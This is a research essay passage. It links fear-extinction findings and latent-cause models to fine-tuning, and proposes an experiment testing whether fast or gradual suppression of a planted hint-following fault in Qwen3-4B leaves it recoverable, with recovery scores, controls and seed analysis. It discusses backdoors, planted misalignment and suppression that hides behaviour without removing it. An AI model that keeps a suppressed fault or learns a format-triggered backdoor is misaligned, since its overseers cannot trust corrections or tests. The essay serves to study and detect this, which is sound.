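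Shiban and colleagues measured how strongly a sudden noise startled the students while they looked at each animal. After standard extinction, the average startle score was 51.6 for the spider and 46.7 for the scorpion. After gradual extinction, the scores were almost equal, at 46.3 and 46.6. But the groups did not differ in skin conductance, which rises with arousal, or in how likely they thought an unpleasant event was. Wang and colleagues point out that the groups' startle responses already differed at the end of extinction. The spider was also the threatening animal for everyone, so the students' existing feelings about spiders may have affected the results.

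Wang and colleagues then ran their own study with 108 people, 36 for each of Gershman and colleagues' three schedules. One picture came with an electric shock and another did not. They tested renewal by using one setting for conditioning and the final test, and another for extinction. The study was inconclusive because the gradual and reversed groups never stopped responding more strongly to the picture paired with the shock, so they had no suppressed fear that could return. Participants may have noticed the pattern of shocks and kept expecting more. The change of setting may also have put the gradual schedule at a disadvantage, as the change of box did for rats.

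Wang and colleagues also review other human studies. In three experiments with 107, 157 and 75 people, Quintero and colleagues found no advantage for gradual extinction in reinstatement or reacquisition. They measured only how strongly people expected a shock. In another study, people learned to associate a cue with chocolate mousse. Those who had gradual extinction were slower to expect the mousse again than those who had standard extinction, but the two groups did not differ in their desire for it.

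### One cause or two

Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, turn the idea of separate memories into a calculation. A latent cause is an unobserved state of the world, such as a dangerous period or a safe one, that an animal might infer from events. On each trial, the model gives every possible cause a probability proportional to

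prior weight × P(tone | cause) × P(shock or no shock | cause).

The prior weight of an old cause is b plus e^(−kt) for each earlier trial that the model attributed to it, where t is the time since that trial. A cause therefore has more weight if it was active often and recently. A completely new cause has a fixed weight α. After each trial, the model updates its estimate V of how likely the active cause is to produce a shock:

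V ← V + η(x − V),

where x is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock. The learning rate η applies to this estimate, not to the weights of a network. The model learns the probability of a tone in the same way.

Song and colleagues set α to 0.2, b to 0.1 and k to 0.1. The learning rate is 0.4 for a shock and 0.2 for anything else, and a new cause starts with a probability of 0.05 for a shock and 0.5 for a tone. With these values, three pairings raise the first cause's probabilities to 0.795 for a shock and 0.744 for a tone. If t is in hours, that cause has a prior weight of about 0.372 a day later. The table gives the calculation for the first tone without a shock, which is trial 1 in the abrupt schedule and trial 2 in the gradual one.

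| Schedule | Old cause | New cause | Probability that the cause is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0.372 × 0.744 × 0.205 = 0.057 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 63% |
| Gradual | 1.37 × 0.795 × 0.123 = 0.134 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.095 | 42% |

The gradual schedule differs from the abrupt one on trial 1, because it includes a shock. The old cause predicts that shock well, so the model attributes the trial to it. This makes the old cause recently active, which raises its weight from 0.372 to 1.37. The reversed schedule also begins with a shock and diverges from the gradual one only later, when it presents four tones in a row without shock. In Song and colleagues' simulations, a single cause was the better explanation by the end of the gradual schedule, while two causes were better for the abrupt and reversed schedules.

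If there are two causes, the unshocked tones count only toward the new, safe one, so the dangerous cause keeps its shock probability of 0.795 however long extinction lasts. With a single cause, the gradual schedule lowers this probability to about 0.07. After 30 days, the model no longer gives extra weight to the more recent cause, so the dangerous one has about a 27% chance of being active when the tone plays. Without the memory test on the day after extinction, the model then predicts about a 23% chance of a shock after the abrupt schedule and 6% after the gradual one.

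The original latent-cause theory inspired the rat experiments but could not explain why the gradual and reversed schedules had different effects. To explain the difference, Song and colleagues had to add several assumptions, including that rats settle on the most likely explanation between sessions and tend to repeat their last response. They also adjusted the parameters to fit the results. Even so, the revised model predicts only the ranking of the schedules. For example, it predicts no overall rise in fear after the reversed schedule, but the rats' fear increased.

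Two years before Kennedy and colleagues published their results, Song and colleagues correctly predicted that gradually weakening the shocks would also prevent fear from returning, as long as the early steps were small.

In an older experiment by Robert Rescorla, gradual extinction protected against reinstatement less well than standard extinction did, which is harder to explain. Song and colleagues suggest that Rescorla's 0.5-milliampere reminder shocks were too weak to remind the rats of danger. But Kennedy and colleagues also used 0.5-milliampere reminders and found the benefit of gradual extinction in two of their experiments.

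The timing of extinction can matter, as can the order of the shocks. Song and colleagues cite a study in which little fear returned when extinction began within an hour of conditioning, but much more did when it began one or three days later. In another, less fear returned after nine extinction trials when researchers spread them over three sessions than when they gave them all in one. The model can reproduce the second result only with a lower value of α. The shocks stopped abruptly in both studies, so extinction can last without a gradual schedule.

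### Gradual schedules in neural networks

A standard neural network responds to an abrupt change differently from a rat. When its training switches from one task to another, it usually forgets the first quickly and drastically, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) explains. This forgetting is clearest when the network has no way to tell the tasks apart. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), simulated electrical networks forgot the most when the second task required the opposite answers to the same inputs. But these tests measure outputs, so some of the apparent forgetting could be suppression.

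The nearest parallel to latent causes is in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022). Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained small networks on one task and then another. When the tasks were similar, the network mostly reused the units that had learned the first task, but when they were very different, it used idle units and left the old ones almost unchanged. Forgetting was worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, because the network partly reused the old units and so changed them.

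A large change therefore protected the old task, as the latent-cause account predicts. But the researchers had already separated the two tasks by giving each its own output weights. They also switched tasks abruptly every time, so they varied the size of the change but not its speed.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, varied how abruptly the training data changed. One of their methods mixes examples from an old task and a new one, and gradually raises the new task's share. Another blends the correct answers. They trained networks on long series of tasks to test whether the networks could still learn new ones. In one image-labeling test, accuracy on new tasks fell sharply after about 20 abrupt changes but stayed almost perfect when each change took place in steps of 2%.

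Their explanation resembles the revision of an old memory. Training moves the weights toward a low point of the loss, and changing the task moves that low point. If it moves a little at a time, the weights can follow it, but after a sudden change they may get stuck where the loss is higher. Liu and Mou prove this for a simplified case. However, they measured how well the networks learned new tasks, not whether anything of the old tasks remained. *Forgetting is Everywhere* reports that its measure of forgetting jumps when the data change abruptly, but this doesn't show what later training could restore.

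Some unlearning methods also spread the change over time, usually by ordering the examples. In *CUFG*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make image classifiers forget examples in order of difficulty, starting with the easiest, and judge difficulty by the classifier's confidence. They compare the result with a classifier retrained without those examples. On average, the ordering reduced the gap between the two from 2.38 to 2.18 percentage points when the classifier had to forget 10% of the data, and from 5.25 to 5.11 when it had to forget half. These gains are small, and the main experiments include no relearning test. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar curriculum to gradient ascent in language models.

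*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) varies the timing of unlearning instead of the order, comparing unlearning everything before fine-tuning with spreading the same proportion of unlearning through fine-tuning. Doing it all beforehand was sometimes extremely harmful, apparently because it disrupted basic knowledge from pretraining. The study measures performance on the fine-tuning tasks, so it doesn't show whether the unlearned material could return.

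No known study has phased in corrections to a language model's unwanted behavior and then tested how much of the behavior came back.

### What a language model would need

Higher learning rates left less of the old mechanism in some of the small models and suppressed some backdoor-like behaviors that lower rates could not. The rat experiments favor gradual change, but the two findings need not conflict, because a developer could use a high learning rate and still introduce the corrections gradually.

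Lowering the learning rate in the latent-cause model works in the same direction as a gradual schedule. When Song and colleagues halved the model's learning rates and removed its tendency to repeat responses, it tended to infer a single cause, and fear no longer returned after the reversed schedule. We can infer little about fine-tuning from this, because the learning rate in their model controls how quickly an animal revises its expectations of each cause.

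The latent-cause account could apply to a language model only if the model had some way to tell suppression training apart from other situations. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) uses a separate procedure that infers the current cause and feeds it to the network as an extra input. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such procedure, so the cue would have to come from the prompt, for instance if every corrected question came from the same exam or used the same format. Jain and colleagues' small model responded to such a cue when it stopped counting "a" in prompts with one symbol but continued in prompts with either of two others.

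Without a cue, the model can't keep two answers to the same question separate. If 30% of hinted questions have corrected answers and the rest follow the hint, the model's average error is smallest when it gives the hinted answer a probability of 70%. As the share of corrections rises, that probability falls. The gradual schedule would slow suppression, but the old behavior would have no separate context in which to survive.

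Even with a cue, speed would matter only if an abrupt change made the model rely on the cue more than a gradual change does. Surprise seems to make rats rely more on a cue, but it may not do so in a network. With the Adam optimizer, larger errors barely increase the size of the updates, except briefly just after the data changes.

A gradual schedule could even make things worse. Suppose the corrected questions use one format and the faulty ones another. A gradual schedule mixes the two, so the model can reduce its error by learning to follow hints in one format and ignore them in the other. It would then have a backdoor triggered by the faulty questions' format. An abrupt schedule shows the model only corrected questions, so learning to distinguish the formats does less to reduce its error.

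## How to test the effect of speed on its own

No known experiment has varied the speed of suppression while holding the amount of training fixed, then measured recovery against a model that never had the fault. A small laboratory could run one with existing models and data.

### Models and training runs

Qwen3-4B trained to follow hints is a good starting point because He and colleagues have released their code and data. The trained model switched to the hinted option 71.9% of the time, so there is plenty of behavior to suppress. Hint-following is also easy to score because each answer ends by naming an option. Scoring emergent misalignment requires another model as a judge, and judges can disagree widely. He and colleagues found that three judges rated 3.8%, 8.3% and 12.1% of answers as misaligned after the same SFT treatment.

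The control is another copy of Qwen3-4B, trained on the same questions with correct reasoning and no hints. It then goes through the same suppression training as the faulty model, because that training could itself make a model resist hints.

Each run uses a learning rate of 0.000003, 0.00001 or 0.00003 and updates every weight. The rate stays constant after a short warm-up, so one number describes the whole run. All runs use the same batch size and no weight decay, because both can affect how quickly old representations erode.

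The laboratory then tests each learning rate with each data schedule. In a switched run, every hinted question has the correct answer from the first step. In a phased-in run, the share of corrected questions rises evenly from none to all over 400 steps and stays there. Phasing in the corrections also gives the model the equivalent of 200 steps of practice at the fault, so a fair comparison needs a delayed switch, which uses the same examples as the phased-in run but puts all the faulty ones first. The control must never learn the fault, so in its runs the laboratory replaces the faulty examples with the same questions without hints.

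The early practice probably strengthens the fault more at higher learning rates. Comparisons between learning rates should therefore rely mainly on the ordinary switched runs, while comparisons between schedules should rely mainly on the phased-in and delayed runs.

The laboratory should continue every run for at least ten times as long as suppression took, and save copies of the model along the way. The French and English model trained by Luo and colleagues stopped producing French long before step 100, but its representations of French faded only after that, so a shorter run might never reach the stage where the learning rate matters most. However, at 32 examples per step, a run of 10,000 steps would repeat He and colleagues' 1,000 suppression questions 320 times, and the model could memorize the answers. The laboratory would therefore need more questions, with a new hint each time a question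 appears. Hints are easy to vary, since the templates for claims by an authority alone give 1,500 wordings.

Three learning rates, three schedules and two models make 18 runs for each random seed. A pilot could use only the four switched runs at the lowest and highest rates.

### Matching fast runs with slow ones

A fast run and a slow run can't be equal in every respect. Suppose the lowest learning rate takes 1,000 steps to bring hint-following down to 5%, while a rate ten times as high takes 60. The table compares the slow run at step 1,000 with copies of the fast run saved at different steps. The recovery scores are invented. A score of 0 means the model relearns the fault no more easily than the control, and 1 means suppression had no lasting effect.

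| What the two runs have in common | Slow run, steps | Fast run, steps | Slow run, recovery | Fast run, recovery | Fast minus slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-following rate of 5% | 1,000 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Displacement | 1,000 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 |
| Learning rate × steps | 1,000 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Number of steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Faster training appears to hide more of the fault when the same two runs are compared at equal behavior or displacement, but to remove more when they are compared at equal steps or an equal product of learning rate and steps. An experimenter who made only one of these four comparisons could therefore report either conclusion.

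Matching the runs on behavior suits a developer who stops training as soon as the tests no longer find the behavior, but it gives the fast run much less training. Matching the number of steps suits a developer with a fixed computing budget, though the fast run then gets ten times the dose. This difference in dose can greatly affect the results. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) tested several unlearning methods with ten passes through the data at each of five learning rates. One method's score for unlearning quality varied by 0.55 across these rates, but by only 0.03 when an automatic procedure chose the learning rate and the stopping point.

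When runs are matched on learning rate × steps, the fast run can still accumulate more noise, and runs matched on displacement may have moved in different directions.

The laboratory can measure recovery for every saved copy and plot the scores against each measure of dose, instead of choosing one: the number of steps, learning rate × steps, learning rate squared × steps, and displacement. If the curves for all three learning rates coincide on one of these plots, that measure is enough to explain the differences in recovery between learning rates. If they never coincide, the learning rate has an effect that none of these measures captures. Luo and colleagues used this approach to separate suppression from the loss of representations.

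### A recovery score

The relearning test retrains each model on faulty examples and measures hint-following at several budgets, such as 4, 16 and 64 steps. For a budget of k steps, let S(k) be the rate in the suppressed model and C(k) the rate in the control. Let F be the faulty model's rate before suppression. The recovery score is

R = Σ [S(k) − C(k)] / Σ [F − C(k)],

where both sums run over the budgets.

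Suppose the faulty model followed 72% of hints. After retraining for 4, 16 and 64 steps, the suppressed model follows 12%, 40% and 66%, while the control follows 5%, 12% and 40%. The differences add up to 61 points out of a possible 159, so the score is 0.38. Scored separately at 4, 16 and 64 steps, the same model would get 0.10, 0.47 and 0.81, so testing at only one of these could make it look almost clean or almost unchanged.

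*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a similar score. It retrains models for up to 64 steps and measures recovery as a share of what each model had lost, so a model that forgot very little does not look robust just because it has little to regain. But the score does not compare recovery with that of a control.

The formula adds up the differences before dividing because the ratio at a single budget becomes unstable once the control has almost learned the fault. If the control learns it within a few steps, the test can't detect much retention, and the laboratory should retrain at a lower learning rate.

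The score can also be negative, which can reflect damage or strong suppression as well as removal. *UNO* (2025) studied image generators and found that every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits relearned the forgotten class less well than the control, while every one trained on faces relearned it better. Each result came from one run.

### Choosing the relearning budget

Even the control will learn the fault if it is retrained enough, so the test needs a limit on retraining. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, argue for a small, fixed amount. They retrained each unlearned model for five passes over 50 documents from the data it was supposed to forget. With so little retraining, recovery depends on how easily the knowledge returns, not on how much computing power the tester has. Using the same amount for every model also makes the results comparable.

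The table shows some of the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model that was supposed to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Before unlearning, it answered 57.0% of the hazardous questions and 65.7% of general questions correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Hazardous questions, unlearned | Hazardous questions, retrained | Gain, points | General questions, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
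| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 | 64.7% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 | 62.9% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0.0 | 26.8% |

The DPO model had lost only about 5 points and regained all of them, so its much smaller gain than RMU's does not show that DPO is more robust. All five models that were changed without being wrecked regained about 95% or more of what they had lost, so the order of the gains mostly reflects how much each model had forgotten. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one budget, and a smaller one might have shown which knowledge returned most easily. They also had no control that had never learned the material.

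The model regained nothing after gradient ascent because that method had wrecked it. It gained almost nothing after three other methods because they had barely changed it.

TRIAGE includes a check that helps identify both problems. For a set of texts, it calculates the average squared gradient of the loss for each weight. If F and F′ are the lists of these values before and after unlearning, the shift is ‖F − F′‖/‖F‖. After RMU, the shift was 7.1% on the forgotten subject, 6.0% on related material that the model should keep, and 0.2% on unrelated text. After gradient ascent, the shifts were 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, and the large shift on unrelated text indicates general damage.

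The check can't replace a relearning test. On a different model, Zephyr 7B, gradient ascent also caused general damage, but retraining still brought back 16.5 points of accuracy. Ataee and Triantafillou report a rank correlation of 0.65 between the shift on the forgotten subject and the gain after retraining, but much of it comes from methods that barely changed the model, so there was nothing to regain. Among the five methods that changed the model and left it working, DPO caused the largest shift but had the smallest gain.

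Fixed budgets are still useful if the laboratory sets several in advance and applies each to every model. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) used seven budgets, the largest a hundred times the smallest. Recovery after the standard unlearning methods rose toward a ceiling as the budget grew, while recovery after the paper's own method was far lower at every budget. The ranking of methods can change with the budget, though. In He and colleagues' Qwen3-4B runs, hint-following was about 7.5% for both SFT and PEARL after retraining on 500 faulty examples, but SFT did better after 2,000.

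*Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrains each model at three learning rates and reports the highest recovery. If the laboratory does this for the suppressed model, it must do the same for the control, or the comparison will be biased toward finding that the suppressed model retained the behavior.

### Other measurements

Several further tests can detect retention that relearning misses, and each needs the same measurement on the control.

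*Erase or Hide?* does its harmless retraining on 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions. The result to compare is the change in hint-following minus the change in the control.

Rounding the weights to 4 bits is another test, but it favors fast runs. Their weight changes are larger and so more likely to survive rounding, whether or not the runs removed the behavior.

Researchers should train probes on one set of questions and hint types and test them on another. Whether the faulty model would have followed the hint on a given question is a better target than which option the hint names, since any competent model may represent the named option.

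In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) measure how similar an unlearned model's internal activations on the forgotten records are to those of a control model that never saw those records, then subtract the median similarity for the retained records. A result of zero means that the unlearned model resembles the control as closely on the forgotten records as on the retained ones. They tested four unlearning methods, each with three amounts of data to forget. All four passed the usual tests of outputs, but in 10 of the 12 cases the activations still differed significantly from the control's. Their networks were small and classified rows of tabular data. The proposed experiment could use hinted questions in place of the forgotten records and unhinted questions in place of the retained ones.

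Suppression may also be limited to the kinds of hints used in training. He et al. used four kinds: grading code, metadata, claims by an authority and system notes. The laboratory could plant the fault with all four but suppress it with only the first three. If the model still follows system notes, suppression didn't carry over to them. Speed could affect this, since suppression spread further at high learning rates in the elephant experiments on Qwen3-235B.

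General ability should be measured with both a broad test of knowledge and a test closely related to the suppressed behavior. For hint-following, the related test could use prompts that give a correct fact needed for the answer, such as the boiling point of a solvent, before the question. A model that has learned to ignore everything before the question would pass the hint test but fail this one.

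### What each account predicts

The four accounts below make different predictions about the recovery score. "Dose alone" means that only learning rate × steps matters. "No effect" means that neither speed nor further training changes what remains. The columns for equal rate × steps and equal displacement compare copies saved long after suppression, when noise accounts for most of the displacement.

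| Account | Higher rate, stopped at suppression | Higher rate, same rate × steps | Higher rate, same displacement | Phased in instead of a delayed switch | Long training after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-driven drift | Slightly lower | Lower | Equal | About equal | Falls, much sooner at higher rates |
| Latent causes | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Lower | Stays high after a switch |
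| Dose alone | Equal if suppression takes the same dose | Equal | Higher | Equal | Falls in proportion to rate × steps |
| No effect | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal | Unchanged |

Under noise-driven drift, erosion depends on the learning rate squared times the number of steps. A fast run with ten times the slow run's learning rate and a tenth of its steps therefore produces ten times as much erosion. To match the slow run's displacement, the fast run has to stop after a hundredth of the slow run's steps, and erosion should then be equal in both. At that point, the fast run's learning rate times its number of steps is only a tenth of the slow run's, so the dose account predicts more recovery after the fast run.

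The clearest prediction of latent-cause theory, which explains why fear returns less after gradual extinction, is that after an abrupt switch the old behavior should survive as a separate memory that further training doesn't change. Even a very long run should therefore leave the recovery score high. The model may need a cue in the prompt to keep the old and new behaviors separate. An experiment could test this by giving the faulty and corrected questions different formats in half of the runs. If phasing in the corrections reduces recovery only in those runs, that would support the theory. If it increases recovery there, the model may have learned to use the format as a trigger.

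Crossing the two factors also shows whether they interact. A gradual schedule might help only at low learning rates, for instance, and an experiment that varied one factor at a time would miss this.

The fast runs could also recover more at equal learning rate × steps, an outcome that is not in the table and that none of the four accounts explains.

### Chance and damage

Differences between seeds could easily hide an effect of speed. When He and colleagues retrained GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 faulty examples, the standard deviation across three seeds ranged from 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the method. With a standard deviation of 3 points, five seeds per condition would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 points, and ten seeds would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points.

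Comparing speeds within each seed makes better use of the seeds. Cosma and Finke gave each original model and its control the same random starting point, so that differences between them wouldn't just reflect different starts. Here, each seed should produce one faulty model and one control, and every speed should start from copies of that pair. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used a paired comparison of two methods and found a difference in recovery of −0.101, with a standard deviation of 0.032 and the same sign in all three seeds.

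More test questions also help. He et al. tested 200 of their 1,003 held-out questions, and the suppressed Qwen3-4B models answered a little under half of those correctly without a hint. That leaves a standard error of about 3 points on a hint-following rate of 10%, and using all 1,003 questions would cut it to 1.4. But a thousand answers from one model are still evidence about only one training run, so they can't make up for a lack of seeds.

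The laboratory should choose its analysis before it sees the results. When Cosma and Finke subtracted the mean similarity for retained records instead of the median, the number of significant results in one test fell from 12 of 12 to 3, and the sign changed in 5. Many outcomes and four ways of matching give an experimenter even more chances to find an effect by accident.

Damage is a problem mainly for the fastest runs. Giving the control the same training helps, because damage that slows relearning should slow it in both models. But if both have collapsed, neither can relearn anything and the recovery score is meaningless. A run should therefore count only if its control can still learn the fault within the largest budget. As a further safeguard, Xiao and colleagues used the model's loss on ordinary text to decide when to stop unlearning. The laboratory could add a similar check to the four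 comparisons above by comparing fast and slow copies at equal loss on such text.

### Planted faults and natural ones

The proposed experiment needs a planted fault because it needs a control. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a similar reason for using planted faults: when misalignment occurs naturally, researchers often don't know the ground truth and have trouble controlling other influences.

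A planted fault can be unusually superficial, though. He and colleagues created the hint-following examples by inserting short passages into otherwise ordinary reasoning. They assembled each passage from stock sentences such as "I'll follow this signal," drawing each part from a list of about ten. Fast training might suppress these sentences without affecting a deeper tendency to trust hints, or there might be no deeper tendency. The laboratory should at least check whether, after suppression, the models still choose the hinted option without mentioning the hint.

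The way researchers plant a fault can also change the results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites work by Szablewski and colleagues, who found that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how the organisms were trained. The experiment should plant the same fault in at least two ways. One could be training on written examples, as He and colleagues did, and another could be reinforcement learning that rewards the hinted option, which is closer to how a model might learn to cheat in ordinary training. The experiment should also vary how long the fault is trained, since longer training made backdoors harder to suppress, even when the extra training came after the behavior was already perfect.

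Qwen3-4B already switched to the hinted option 19.8% of the time before anyone trained it to follow hints, so the laboratory could also test a natural version of the fault. It could suppress this tendency at the same learning rates and with the same corrected questions. It would have no true control without pretraining the model again, but it could bring the tendency back with the same retraining and check whether the fast and slow runs rank in the same order as for the planted fault. If they don't, the effect of speed probably depends on how the model acquired the fault, and the planted results would be a poor guide for developers.
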